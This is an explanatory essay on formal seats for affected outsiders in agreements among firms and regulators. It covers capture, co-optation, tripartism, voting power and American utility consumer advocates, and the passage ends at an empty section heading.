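# Outsider seats in agreements among the powerful: consumer representatives, observers, tripartism and multistakeholder bodies

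## What is an outsider seat, and what problem is it meant to solve?

An outsider seat is a formal place, in the body that makes or runs an agreement, for people whom the agreement affects but whose consent it doesn't require. A consumer representative on a product standards committee holds one, as does a public member of a medical licensing board, who represents patients rather than doctors. The seat is meant to address the worry that companies and governments, which often have good reasons to agree with one another, may reach agreements that harm people who aren't represented.

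Washing powder is a good example. In the early 2000s Europe's three leading producers, Henkel, Procter & Gamble and Unilever, worked through their trade association on lighter powders and less packaging waste (Branna, 2011). A company that shrinks its box alone may look like worse value next to a rival's bigger box, so there was a sensible case for acting together. But Joaquín Almunia, then the EU's competition commissioner, told the press that the companies had also agreed to protect their market shares, not to cut prices when the packs got smaller, and later to raise prices. According to the European Commission's *Antitrust* statement of April 2011, the cartel lasted from January 2002 to March 2005 and covered eight countries, and the environmental aim required none of it. The Commission fined Procter & Gamble and Unilever €315.2 million. Henkel paid nothing because it had reported the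 cartel. The companies probably began colluding before the environmental plan, since *Laundry detergents cartel* (Autorité de la concurrence, 2011) found that the same three and Colgate-Palmolive were already coordinating prices in France in 1997.

An insider is a party whose consent an agreement requires and who expects to gain from it, such as the producers here. An outsider is a person or group whom the agreement affects but whose consent it does not require, such as the shoppers. A small detergent maker that nobody invited would also be an outsider, so outsiders need not be poor or weak.

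To end a harmful race by agreement, competitors must tell each other what they will do and trust each other to do it, but a price cartel requires the same things. Insiders can also use a rule to shut out rivals. The economist W. Kip Viscusi argued in 1992 that large firms, once they had paid to meet American limits on cotton dust in the workplace, stopped pressing for changes because the expense now kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think he reached that conclusion too quickly, since a rule can also survive through inertia or because the public likes it. Insiders can also shift risk to outsiders. If safety inspectors go easy on an oil company, people along the coast bear more of the risk of a spill, though neither the inspectors nor the company asked them.

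Regulators and the firms they regulate face a version of the same difficulty. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) model their relationship as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. The firm defects by evading the law, and the regulator defects by enforcing it punitively. If the two expect to keep meeting, cooperation can become stable, because each can respond to the other's defection by defecting later. But repeated meetings also favor corruption, because an inspector can collect more than one bribe and each side has time to learn whether the other will keep quiet.

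Grabosky and Braithwaite's earlier study of 96 Australian agencies found that agencies tended to avoid prosecuting companies when they dealt with few companies in a single industry, when the same inspectors kept visiting the same firms, and when many inspectors came from that industry. Healthy cooperation would produce this pattern, but so would corruption or undue influence. The usual defences, rotating inspectors and narrowing their discretion, break up good working relationships along with bad ones. Ayres and Braithwaite propose keeping the relationship and adding a third party to it.

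AI raises the question of outsider seats again because it may make agreements among the powerful easier to reach and enforce, for instance by finding terms that suit every insider and spotting breaches quickly. AI companies and governments are already making agreements, including a White House accord of September 2026, and most of the people these agreements will affect are not parties to them.

### Capture, co-optation and token seats

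Capture occurs when a body or representative with a duty to the public serves the regulated party instead. Under Carpenter and Moss's strict test, a regulator is captured only if the industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone alleging capture therefore has to give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could refute, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry's efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. Showing that the industry benefited from a rule is not enough.

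Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a new agency and policy. Under weak capture, the industry's influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but some net benefit remains. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common. If they are right, a seat that recovers only part of the lost benefit could still be worth having. Under strong capture, a seat might do harm by lending respectability to a body that should be abolished or replaced.

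Lending respectability in this way is the danger people mean by co-optation, which is taking critics into an organisation so that they support it without changing its course. The sociologist Philip Selznick made the concept well known with *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), and *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021) traces a line of research on struggles between interest groups inside organisations back to that book. Arnstein (1969) gives an American example in *Ladder of Citizen Participation*, writing that some mayors boasted in private of hiring militant Black leaders to muzzle them and destroy their credibility.

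A token seat is one whose holder the insiders can outvote, keep uninformed or ignore without consequences for themselves, even if the holder is entirely loyal to the outsiders. Arnstein describes a meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, to plan six playgrounds for small children in a neighbourhood that was half Black and half white. The residents at the meeting were elected representatives, and almost all of them were going to three to five meetings a week. Several Black representatives pointed out that the plan put four playgrounds in the white district and two in theirs. A city official replied with a long technical explanation about costs per square foot and available land. Most of the residents did not understand it, and they endorsed the plan, although federal observers could see that the available money allowed a fairer split. Arnstein thinks the influence of people in this position depends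 largely on the quality of their technical help and on how well their community has organised to press its demands.

### Two kinds of tripartism

The word "tripartism" has different meanings in two separate literatures. In regulatory tripartism, as Ayres and Braithwaite propose it, a public interest group joins the regulator and the firm as a third player, with access to information, a place in negotiations and standing to sue. Labour tripartism is joint governance by governments, employers' organisations and workers' organisations. It is the founding principle of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards. The ILO's *National Tripartite Social Dialogue* (2013) defines it as decision-making on an equal footing. This means equal consideration for each side's views, not necessarily equal numbers of representatives.

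In labour tripartism the three parties are fixed, and unions and employers' organisations owe their seats, in the ILO's view, to their membership. The ILO accepts that they may bring in other groups, for example on environmental questions, which some call "tripartism plus". But it insists that this should strengthen the original three and not dilute them. Ayres and Braithwaite would instead fill the third seat case by case, with whichever group can best contest the public interest behind a particular law. That could be an environmental group, a trade union where the law concerns safety at work, or even the trade association of car rental firms where it concerns the quality of cars. In their view, a group with a private interest can still be useful, because there is no objective way to separate private interests from public ones.

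The two also differ in scope. Ayres and Braithwaite designed the simplest version of their scheme for enforcing existing rules, and they concede that a single group would be too narrow a basis for writing new ones. Labour tripartism also covers making laws and policies. This affects who counts as an outsider. If a government cannot settle a wage policy without the unions, the unions are insiders to that agreement, and non-union workers may be outsiders.

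### Kinds of seat

Outsider seats differ a lot in what they allow. In rough order of strength, they are:

| Seat | What its holder can do | What insiders can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | Attend, and often speak and receive papers | Decide everything |
| Adviser | Give formal advice before a decision | Reject the advice |
| Minority vote | Vote, propose changes and put a dissent on the record | Outvote the holder |
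| Equal vote | Block a proposal if the outsiders vote together, and trade support for concessions | Wait out a deadlock, or win over one outsider |
| Veto over listed matters | Stop a decision on those matters | Decide everything else, and dispute what the list covers |
| Right to sue from outside | Ask a court or regulator to change or overturn a decision | Act first, and outspend the holder on lawyers |

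Arnstein's ladder is an early scale of this kind. She drew its eight rungs from three American federal programmes. The bottom two, manipulation and therapy, are not participation. Informing, consultation and placation are forms of tokenism, and only partnership, delegated power and citizen control give citizens real power. An observer is roughly at the level of informing, and an equal vote is close to partnership. A few hand-picked poor people on a public board count as placation, because if they answer to no constituency and the old elite keeps the majority, it can leave them "outvoted and outfoxed". Arnstein admitted that in real life there might be 150 rungs with less sharp distinctions among them. An observer with good papers and a good economist can probably sometimes achieve more than a voting member with neither.

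Outsiders may not always need to attend. In the early 1980s the Australian Federation of Consumer Organizations had the resources to sit on only about fifty of the national standards body's committees at a time. It declined places on many others "for the time being" and asked for draft standards and minutes instead. Ayres and Braithwaite, one of whom held a post at the federation, argue that this kept some pressure on those committees, because the federation could join later if it disliked what it read. This is a participant's account, not a measured effect, but the mechanism is plausible as long as the threat to join is credible.

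The right to sue differs from the rest of the list because its holder doesn't need a seat. It is also the hardest to rank, since its strength depends on the court and on who pays the lawyers. The main American example is the consumer advocate, an office or group with the standing and money to argue for utility customers before a regulator or a court. According to *Public Utilities Commissions and Consumer Advocates*, a guide from the National Council on Electricity Policy (NCEP), legislatures created these offices because regulators' decisions greatly affect individual customers, who could not realistically take part in such complex proceedings. *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions* (Holburn and Vanden Bergh, 2006) counts 31 states that set one up in the 25 years from 1970. The offices vary in how independent they are likely to be. NCEP lists state budgets, charges on utilities, membership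 dues and philanthropy among their sources of money. The governor appoints the head in some states, and the legislature or the attorney general does in others. Five states have no advocate.

Some laws let private people sue to enforce a public statute. English law relied heavily on such suits in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries. Ayres and Braithwaite report that when the US Congress revived them in the False Claims Act, many private cases followed, mostly against defence contractors whom the plaintiffs suspected of defrauding the Treasury.

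Legal rights can also make a weaker seat more useful. *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive* (Laufer 2023) draws on Daniel Schwarcz's research on insurance regulation to argue that an advocate who cannot join rulemaking, appear at hearings or appeal has little to bargain with. The washing powder buyers had only the right to sue. Anyone the cartel had harmed could seek damages in a national court, where the Commission's decision was binding proof that the cartel had existed and was illegal. But buyers could sue only after paying the higher prices, and a single household's loss was presumably too small to justify hiring a lawyer.

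### How to tell whether a seat changed an outcome

A good result for outsiders does not show that their seat produced it. If a board gives consumers a seat and its next decision pleases them, the seat may have caused that decision, or the board may have been about to make it anyway. Carpenter and Moss criticise the economist George Stigler, and many who followed him, for a similar mistake: inferring the purpose of a regulation from who gains by it. Almost any regulation benefits somebody, so a search for winners will nearly always succeed.

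A better method is to compare similar places with and without the seat, before and after it appears. In one imaginary state, the regulator allowed utilities a return of 13% before the state created a consumer advocate and 12% afterwards, a fall of 1 percentage point. In a similar state with no advocate, the return fell from 13.5% to 12.8% over the same years, or 0.7 points. The estimated effect of the advocate is the difference between the two falls, 0.3 points. Because each state is compared with its own past, lasting differences between the states don't affect the estimate, even those nobody has thought to measure. *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy in the electric utility sector* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2013) studies American electricity regulation with controls for both observed and unobserved characteristics of the states.

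The comparison can still mislead because of when states create the seat. A government that favours consumers may set up an advocate and, in the same year, appoint regulators who would have held prices down without one. The comparison would then credit the advocate with the regulators' work. Holburn and Vanden Bergh found evidence that politics influences the timing. Governments under Democratic control were generally significantly more likely to create advocates when they were less sure of re-election, especially advocates for residential customers alone. Holburn and Vanden Bergh explain this as an attempt to protect a friendly but disorganised group from later governments.

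If so, the bias can also run the other way. When a less friendly government takes over and prices rise, the advocate looks useless even if prices would have risen more without it. A careful study has to account for who was in power and who sat on the commission, both when the seat was created and afterwards.

Insiders may never propose a deal if they expect an outsider to fight it, and this effect is the hardest to see. There is some evidence of it in electricity. Holburn and Spiller (2002), in *Interest Group Representation in Administrative Institutions*, found that utilities postpone rate reviews, the proceedings in which a regulator sets their prices and profits, in states with consumer advocates and elected commissioners. Looking only at the regulators' rulings would miss the requests that utilities chose not to make. But not every missing review is a win for customers, since a utility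 whose costs are falling may avoid a review to keep charging the old price.

Researchers can recover part of this by counting how often insiders ask for things, and by checking drafts and minutes for proposals that shrank after an outsider objected. Records can also link a specific change to a specific seat. Laufer credits the Texas office that represents insurance consumers with driving a rule change that shortened the deadline for health plans to answer verification requests. There will be no such record of a proposal that insiders dropped before anyone wrote it down.

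## How can a seat change an agreement, and how can insiders neutralise it?

Law professor Ian Ayres and sociologist John Braithwaite argued for a third seat in an article, *Tripartism* (1991), and then in a chapter of *Responsive Regulation*. They call their argument purely theoretical. They explain how such a seat could change a deal between a regulator and a firm, but leave open how often this happens in practice.

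### Why cooperation breeds capture

Ayres and Braithwaite take their prisoner's dilemma from a pollution game devised by the political scientist John Scholz. A flexible regulator overlooks technical breaches, and a strict one insists on the letter of every rule. Scholz gives each combination of choices a yearly result, in tons of sulphur removed and in costs to the firm:

| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator is strict |
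|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

If the firm and the regulator meet only once, the firm saves $1 million by evading, whatever the regulator does, and the regulator removes another 25 tons by being strict, whatever the firm does. So the firm evades, the regulator is strict, and 75 tons are removed at a cost of $3 million, although they could have removed 100 tons for $2 million.

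Repeated meetings can get the regulator and the firm out of this. Suppose the regulator plays tit for tat, starting out flexible and then being flexible if the firm complied last time and strict if it evaded. A firm that evades once and then complies saves $1 million in the first round, but in the second it faces a strict regulator and pays $4 million instead of $2 million. Evasion therefore doesn't pay if the firm gives the next round more than half the weight of the present one. That weight depends partly on the firm's patience and partly on the chance of another meeting. If there is only a 40% chance that the same inspector will return, and a new inspector would start out flexible, the firm does better to evade.

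But an inspector who is sure to return is also worth bribing or befriending. In Australian data that Ayres and Braithwaite describe as highly speculative, corruption was more likely in agencies that both worked closely with an industry and regularly punished it. One possible reason is that an official who often punishes can offer leniency in return for a bribe.

A third party adds a new kind of punishment to the game because it can act against a regulator who lets the firm off, as well as against the firm itself. Robert Axelrod, the political scientist whose work on tit for tat was the basis for Scholz's, found in computer simulations that punishing those who fail to punish can make stable compliance much more likely.

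### Why some capture is desirable

In Ayres and Braithwaite's model, lobbying changes what the regulator cares about. The regulator gives the firm's interests a weight of α and the public's interests a weight of 1 − α. It ignores the firm's costs when α = 0 and wants whatever the firm wants when α = 1.

In Scholz's table, each step is worth 25 tons to the regulator or $1 million to the firm, so both sides' outcomes can be scored from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). Cooperation scores 3 for both. Being strict with an honest firm scores 4 for the regulator and 1 for the firm, so a partly captured regulator values it at 4 − 3α. Once α exceeds one third, this value falls below 3, and the regulator prefers to cooperate with an honest firm. If the two were previously stuck in mutual hostility, they can now cooperate, and both gain. Ayres and Braithwaite call this efficient capture. According to the review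 essay *Overcoming Barriers to Better Regulation* (1993), the firm makes the agency consider costs it may have disregarded.

But sympathy for the firm also weakens the regulator's will to punish. Letting a cheat off scores 1 for the regulator and 4 for the firm, so a captured regulator values it at 1 + 3α, while mutual hostility is worth 2. Here too, the regulator prefers to let the cheat off once α exceeds one third. When letting the cheat off replaces cooperation, Ayres and Braithwaite call it inefficient capture, and society loses overall. When it replaces mutual hostility, they call it zero-sum capture, because the firm gains at the public's expense and the total may go up or down.

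On Scholz's figures, the good and bad effects of capture begin at the same point, and Ayres and Braithwaite accept that a firm facing a regulator captured to that degree will cheat. Their claim that capture is desirable up to α = 0.5, where the regulator weighs the firm's interests equally with the public's, therefore holds only if something else keeps punishment credible. They suggest a professional culture that disapproves of hounding honest firms and of letting cheats off, along with a watchdog that can punish cheats itself. They would still condemn a regulator who took a bribe to reach an efficient result, because they care about how officials reach decisions as well as what they decide.

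Tai (2016), in *Regulatory capture and quality*, also concludes that complete immunity from capture is not generally best, but for a different reason. In Tai's model, some lobbying only sways the regulator, while other lobbying also produces information that improves the rule. An industry that could never sway the regulator would have less reason to produce that information. The best regulator is therefore someone who can be swayed by informative lobbying but starts out more opposed to the industry than the politician who appoints them.

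In practice, excessive leniency is probably the bigger worry. A third of the 96 Australian agencies that Braithwaite studied with Peter Grabosky had not prosecuted anyone in three years. Ayres and Braithwaite think many regulators go easy on firms simply because they dislike conflict, so money need not be the cause. A watchdog gives such regulators a reason to be stricter, because leniency towards a firm that cheats now leads to a fight with the watchdog.

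### The three rights

Ayres and Braithwaite would give a public interest group three rights:

- The group and all its members can see all the information that the regulator has.
- The group has a place at the table when the regulator and the firm make a deal.
- The group can sue or prosecute under the law on the same terms as the regulator.

The right to information matters because a group that can't tell honest firms from cheats has good reason to attack both. On the scale above, attacking gets it 4 instead of 3 if the firm is honest, and 2 instead of 1 if the firm is cheating. With the regulator's information, the group can play tit for tat too. Its members can also see what cooperation has gained them, which makes it harder for leaders to win support with loud but useless confrontations.

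A seat lets an outside group object before anyone has spent money. Without one, an environmental group might learn of a pollution plan only after the firm and the regulator have agreed on it and the firm has bought the equipment. Its protest might then force the regulator to demand something else. The group may also know things the others don't. If a nursing home promises to stop serving cold food, the residents can tell whether it has kept the promise because they eat there every day, while an inspector who visits once a year can hardly check.

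The others take the group seriously because it has the right to sue. Ayres and Braithwaite expect groups to use this right rarely, since lawsuits are expensive and leave the decision to a judge. American utility consumer advocates hold a similar right, but the closest match to the full scheme was in Australian workplace safety. When the book came out, most Australian states had recently adopted rules that let elected union safety representatives accompany the inspector, attend the meeting at the end of the visit and receive the report. If they thought the inspector had wrongly failed to act, they could pursue enforcement themselves.

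A group with a seat can also change an agreement by ordinary bargaining. Suppose the law requires 10 units of protection and the firm wants 6. If the regulator and the firm split the difference, they settle at 8. If a watchdog as strong as the firm joins and asks for 14, the result returns to 10. The watchdog would leave the result further from the law than before only if it overshot the legal standard by more than twice as much as the firm undershoots it. Ayres and Braithwaite think this unlikely, because public interest groups seldom match industry in power and courts more readily hear complaints that the state has done too much than that it has done too little. The argument depends on the law being a good one.

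The early evidence was mixed. Joseph Rees studied American workplaces where joint committees of managers and workers took over much of the routine safety inspection. The programme's designers estimated that enforcing the official rules could prevent only 40% to 60% of injuries that cost working time. The committees could also deal with hazards that no rule covered, and they agreed quickly on most problems. When they disagreed, though, managers refused any change unless workers could show that the rules required it, and workers sometimes deferred to a manager who gave no reasons.

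Scholz studied 34 American states and found that cooperative enforcement reduced injuries more effectively, but that labour involvement made enforcement less effective. He measured involvement by complaints per worker. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that poor enforcement may cause complaints, and that filing a complaint is very different from having a seat. They are right that the study is a poor test of their scheme, but it doesn't support the scheme either.

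### How many watchdogs, and who watches them?

A single watchdog may not be enough, because the firm can try to buy its silence as well. In an invented example, a corrupt deal is worth 10 to a firm, the regulator wants 3 to go along with it, and each watchdog wants 2 to stay silent. With one watchdog, the firm pays 5 and keeps 5. With three, it pays 9 and keeps only 1. With four, it would have to pay 11, which is more than the deal is worth, so there is no deal.

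Each added watchdog raises the total cost of buying silence, while the value of the deal stays the same. But this works only if each watchdog can act alone. If the four could sue only by majority vote, the firm would need to silence just two of them, for a total of 7, and the deal would survive. More valuable deals also take more watchdogs to stop. A deal worth 100 would take 49 such watchdogs.

These numbers probably understate the effect of adding watchdogs, because some people won't take money at any price. Ayres and Braithwaite ask what company would be foolish enough to offer a bribe to Ralph Nader, the American consumer campaigner. A larger number of groups makes it more likely that one of them will refuse a bribe, in which case the firm has wasted whatever it paid the rest.

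Adding watchdogs to watch the first ones leads to an endless regress, so Ayres and Braithwaite want rival groups to be able to compete for the seat and members of each group to be able to replace their representative. They borrow the idea from the economic theory of contestable markets, in which a company with few rivals keeps its prices low for fear that high prices would attract new ones. If a firm bribes every existing group, the members have a reason to throw out their leaders or start a new group. This requires every member to have access to the information, though only a few need to read it. The Australian Federation of Consumer Organizations required its representatives on committees to write reports. Few people read them, but interested members did so often enough that representatives were occasionally ousted.

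The political scientist Ross Cheit, who studied how American safety standards are written, doubted that potential challengers matter much. He thought it matters more who actually takes part. Ayres and Braithwaite admit that few real markets are contestable and that studies of American airline routes contradicted the theory. They answer that political influence may be easier to open to challengers than an airline route, but they don't show that it is.

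Any independent watchdog that can wreck a corrupt deal can also wreck a good one. A campaigning group may gain members by refusing to compromise. Ayres and Braithwaite think that exclusion causes much of this behaviour, because a group with no lasting influence has little to lose by grabbing a quick or symbolic victory. They point to the Australian Council of Trade Unions, a powerful body that rarely gave up practical gains for symbolic ones. This is one favourable case, and Braithwaite knew the organisation's leaders from four years on the same advisory council. The theory is plausible, but a group that has campaigned angrily for decades may not change its habits once it is offered a seat.

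### What a vote is worth

On a board that decides by voting, a bloc's share of seats can be a misleading guide to its power. A standard way to measure voting power, named after Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik, is to imagine the members or blocs joining a proposal one at a time, in every possible order. In each order, one of them brings the total up to the number of votes needed. The power of a member or bloc is the share of orders in which it casts those deciding votes.

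If a nine-seat board has five insiders and four outsiders, and each side votes as a bloc, the insiders have all the power under simple majority. Their five votes are enough to pass a proposal, so they are decisive whether they join first or second. The outsiders have no power, despite holding 44% of the seats. If the rules require six votes, neither side can pass anything alone. Whichever bloc joins second is decisive, so each has half the power. Raising the threshold by one vote gives the outsiders more power here than going from one seat to four under simple majority.

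Whether each group votes together matters as much as the threshold. Under the six-vote rule, if the five insiders vote together but the four outsiders vote independently, the outsiders' combined power falls from a half to a fifth, because the insiders need only one of their votes. If instead the outsiders vote together and the insiders independently, the outsiders have two thirds of the power, even under a simple majority.

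The method treats every combination of allies as equally likely, but on real boards some alliances are more likely than others. It also counts blocking a proposal as equal to passing one. A block helps outsiders stop a new price rise, but they need insiders' votes to end an existing harm. Thresholds above a simple majority matter in some decisions at ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names.

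### How insiders neutralise a seat

The easiest way to neutralise a seat is to choose who sits in it. Gaber's *Building "A Ladder of Citizen Participation"* reports that Sherry Arnstein based her ladder on her work in 1967 and 1968 as the chief adviser on citizen participation in Model Cities, a federal programme for poor urban neighbourhoods. Arnstein placed the vast majority of Model Cities programmes on the ladder's placation rung or lower. In urban renewal, city officials picked members of the social elite for citizen advisory committees. The subcommittees that were supposed to protect Black residents mostly served as letterheads that officials used to promote their plans.

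Letting someone else choose who gets the seat can also cause problems. When the US Environmental Protection Agency began negotiating rules with industry and public groups, critics complained of a closed shop. *Tripartism* reports two ideas for making the choice more democratic. Political parties could say in their election platforms which groups they would give a special role. Alternatively, every citizen could receive a voucher to assign public money to a group they choose, and the group that collects the most would get the seat.

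Vouchers would also help against the second method, paying for the seat. Ayres and Braithwaite insist that weak groups need public money for lawyers and technical advisers, and they admit that tripartism will not work without a base of power and information. But whoever provides the money can threaten to take it away. Job prospects can have the same effect. An activist who hopes for a political career may serve a party instead of the group's members, which Ayres and Braithwaite also treat as a form of capture.

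Insiders can also keep the seat holder uninformed. Arnstein describes neighbourhood councils whose members signed a proposal for a centre that would bring doctors and welfare workers into one building. The members had no technical advisers of their own, and nobody told them that the centre, at $2 million a year, would only refer people to the same queues at the same agencies across town, or that the building contractor was the mayor's brother-in-law. Once the centre opened, the old agencies would not talk to residents without a referral from it, which made it harder for residents to get help.

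A seat holder with good information may still have to choose from a list someone else wrote. Repeated surveys in poor neighbourhoods found that mothers most wanted small playgrounds. Arnstein points out that most of the women had no idea what the options were and asked for something small that they might actually get. If they had known that free prepaid health insurance was possible, they might not have ranked playgrounds so high. At a large and mostly hostile meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, officials asked residents to vote on each part of a plan they had no part in writing. The officials began by asking who favoured a health clinic, which an observer compared to asking who favours motherhood.

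Finally, insiders can make the real decision somewhere else. A firm that can't persuade an inspector can go to the inspector's supervisor, then the head of the agency, and then the politicians above. The parties may also settle matters in private and bring the seat-holder a finished agreement. Ayres and Braithwaite would allow private talks, which can be useful, but they want any resulting agreement to come back to a meeting where everyone can discuss it. This rule helps outsiders only to the extent that they can reopen the agreement.

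The three rights work well against some of these methods. Access to the regulator's files makes it harder to keep the group uninformed, and the right to sue lets the group challenge a decision made in another room. The rights do less to control who chooses the group, who pays it and who writes the agenda. Ayres and Braithwaite rely on challengers for the first problem and public funding for the second. They give the agenda less attention, perhaps because their basic scheme covers only enforcement.

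Arnstein wrote to provoke and chose her examples to illustrate the rungs of her ladder, so they can't show how often each method works. In one of her cases, residents did change the plan. Planners in Denver assumed that poor residents needed education about overpriced local shops. The residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the planners agreed to replace the education programme with new credit institutions. The residents were correcting a mistake that the planners had no strong reason to defend.

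### Selznick and the Tennessee Valley Authority

Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots*, the classic study of co-optation, shows that admitting outsiders can change an organisation a great deal, depending on who they are. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) is a federal corporation that Congress created in 1933 to build dams, produce electricity and develop a poor region of the American South. Its leaders promised to work through local institutions instead of imposing plans from Washington. In farming, those institutions were the state agricultural colleges and their advisory services. These had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby in which better-off farmers had the most influence.

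Selznick distinguished informal co-optation, in which an organisation quietly shares real power with a group that could threaten it, from formal co-optation, in which it publicly gives people offices and duties but keeps the power. He found both at the TVA. The farm establishment gained real influence over the TVA, which came to buy less land around its reservoirs for public use and sided with the colleges against other federal farm agencies, including one that helped poor farmers. The local associations of ordinary farmers and electricity users mostly helped carry out programmes that others had designed.

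The TVA needed the cooperation of the colleges and their allies because they could have made serious trouble for a new federal body. This made them closer to insiders than outsiders. The TVA shared power mainly with people in the region who already had some. Tenant farmers and Black farmers, who could cause much less trouble, got little from the promise of local participation.

This is one case, and historians can read it differently. *Power Plays*, a later historical reanalysis of the TVA and Selznick's book, explains the agency's early development through conflicts within the New Deal, the politics of policy networks and "ruthless domination". On that reading, struggles for control among powerful people may explain some decisions that look like concessions made to win local support.

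### How a powerless seat can do harm

Arnstein argues that a seat with no power can be worse than no seat, because it lets officials claim that they considered all sides. In her example of the neighbourhood centre, the council members went round telling their neighbours about the wonderful new service, so officials gained unpaid advocates as well as signatures.

A seat can harm outsiders by replacing their protests. Ayres and Braithwaite observe that groups locked outside do best by attacking publicly, mostly through the press, while groups with a seat at the table tend to negotiate. Negotiating is an advantage if the seat has real power, but otherwise the outsiders have given up their public attacks for nothing. Suppose that protest stops one harmful agreement in five. A seat that ends the protest and stops only one agreement in twenty leaves the outsiders worse off, even though its holder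 wins occasionally.

Judges, journalists and politicians may also look less closely at an agreement if they believe the people it affects helped to make it. Other groups may stay away because the seat seems taken. Meetings can take up time that the seat's holder would otherwise spend organising and building support.

But even a weak seat can be useful. It can give a group early warning of a plan, and the group may be able to leave publicly if the insiders ignore every objection. The threat to leave is strongest when the insiders badly need the appearance of consent and the group can still campaign. A group that depends on the insiders for money or status will find it hard to make that threat.

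### Do interest groups undo the remedy?

The best-known objection to the scheme is that Ayres and Braithwaite put too much faith in the groups that would hold the seats. *Self-interest and responsive regulation*, a 1993 critique, argues that they underestimate the subtle and varied ways in which interest groups exert influence, and that their proposals are therefore unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare.

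In the Australian car industry, one of Ayres and Braithwaite's own examples, unions and manufacturers had long worked together to keep tariffs high at car buyers' expense. A union in the third seat would have strengthened that alliance. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that one consumer representative on the industry's public authority would not have changed it. They hope only that consumers might sometimes win by joining with other opponents of tariffs, such as industries that buy many cars.

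They also recognise that influence often works without payment. Officials may come to believe that what is good for a large company is good for the country, and a watchdog may believe it too. The example of the four watchdogs does not cover this case, because it assumes that the firm must buy their silence, and a firm pays nothing if a shared belief keeps all four quiet. The best reply is that groups with different members and sources of information are less likely to share the belief. Interest groups are also present in regulation without the third seat, and business is usually the best organised. Braithwaite still holds that without a third party "money power" will capture and corrupt regulation. He cites later evidence that responsive regulation works, but several of the studies concern deterrence and enforcement rather than whether a third seat helps.

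The legal scholar Mark Seidenfeld gives a more detailed account of when such arrangements fail. His *Empowering Stakeholders* (2000) responded to American reformers who wanted companies, officials and public groups to design and enforce rules together. It examined three federal experiments that had received overwhelming praise: negotiated rulemaking, lawsuits in which citizens seek penalties for breaches of rules, and Project XL, an Environmental Protection Agency programme. Seidenfeld concluded that none of them was truly collaborative, which in his sense requires that participants seek real consensus instead of an advantage in some larger contest, and that every significantly affected group has a representative.

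Seidenfeld thinks collaboration can work if the issue is local, the groups form a community that is willing to cooperate, and the representatives answer to the people they represent. He recommends trying it one facility at a time. His position is closer to Ayres and Braithwaite's than it first appears, because Braithwaite chose to test tripartism in nursing homes, where an elected residents' council would deal with one owner and one inspector about conditions its members experience daily. They disagree more about national rules and agreements between large companies, which may affect millions of people who have never met.

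*Collaborative Governance in the Administrative State* (1997) makes the opposing case that much of the trouble comes from treating regulation as a contest between represented interests. It proposes that participants share responsibility for solving a problem, treat their solutions as provisional and revise them, with a flexible and engaged agency taking part. Negotiated rulemaking and negotiated permits already had some of these features. This approach could address Seidenfeld's complaint about strategic behaviour if working together changes what the participants want, but it probably won't if they arrive with fixed aims and skilled lawyers to pursue them.

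Even sincere consensus can be the wrong goal. In the published debate *Collaborative Environmental Law*, Eric Orts defends collaboration, and Cary Coglianese replies that making agreement the main aim signals a willingness to give in to interested parties. Coglianese would instead use public engagement to help officials make the best decision for the public overall. On this view, outsiders should supply facts and objections, and officials should be free to decide without everyone's approval. This protects the public from a bad compromise, but it returns the decision to officials, whose possible capture was the reason for adding an outsider.

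Seidenfeld's most difficult condition is that the mainstream of the people whom a rule protects must be able to exclude fringe groups, which may have ideological or organisational reasons to wreck the process. Ayres and Braithwaite need the opposite, because the threat of a challenger keeps their watchdog honest. A mainstream group that can shut out the fringe can also shut out the people who would expose it. One partial solution is to limit who negotiates but let others see the information and sue. Ayres and Braithwaite's simplest version already has one group negotiating at a time, and they trust judges to reject a zealot's weak case. A determined group could still cause long delays, and whether that risk is acceptable depends on how likely the negotiating group is to sell out.

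## Do consumer advocates who can litigate change prices?

American electricity regulation is probably the best place to test whether an outsider who can go to court gets results. Most states have an advocate for utility customers, and regulators publish the profit they allow utilities to earn, so researchers can compare states.

### How a rate case works

About three quarters of American customers buy their power or gas from a private company with a local monopoly, and a state commission decides what that company may charge. A utility that wants to charge more files a rate case. The commission decides which running costs are reasonable and how much useful capital, such as power lines and substations, the company owns (the rate base). It also sets the return that investors may earn on the rate base and divides the bill among households, shops and factories.

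Much of the argument is about the return on equity, the profit rate on the shareholders' part of the capital. If a utility has a rate base of $10 billion and shareholders supplied half of it, each percentage point of return costs customers $50 million a year. The return that a utility's shareholders need can't be looked up, unlike the interest it pays its lenders. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2025) found in *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* that regulators accepted utilities' figures for the cost of debt almost unchanged, but cut the proposed return on equity by about a percentage point.

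*The Increasingly Complex Role of the Utility Consumer Advocate* (Katz and Schneider 2020), written by two former state advocates, compares the hearing to a civil trial. The utility presents its witnesses, the commission's staff and the other parties question them, and the commissioners rule. Until the 1970s nobody at the hearing had the job of representing customers, and a group that wanted to represent them first had to persuade the commission to let it take part. A state advocate can join automatically, sees everything the utility files and brings its own experts. In 2009 the average advocate's office had 10 to 15 staff and a budget of $1 million to $2 million.

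The experts matter because a court may overturn a decision that commissioners can't justify from the evidence. In 2006 the Illinois utility Commonwealth Edison asked for a return of 11.0%. The Citizens Utility Board, the state's consumer advocate, hired a witness who used a different valuation method and argued for much less. The commission didn't adopt the witness's figure, but it allowed 10.045%, less than the 10.19% its own staff had recommended.

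Advocates also win appeals. Pennsylvania's advocate argued that a new state law barred utilities from charging customers for certain construction costs. The commission disagreed, but the state's highest court sided with the advocate, and in 1989 the US Supreme Court upheld that result.

### What changed in states with advocates

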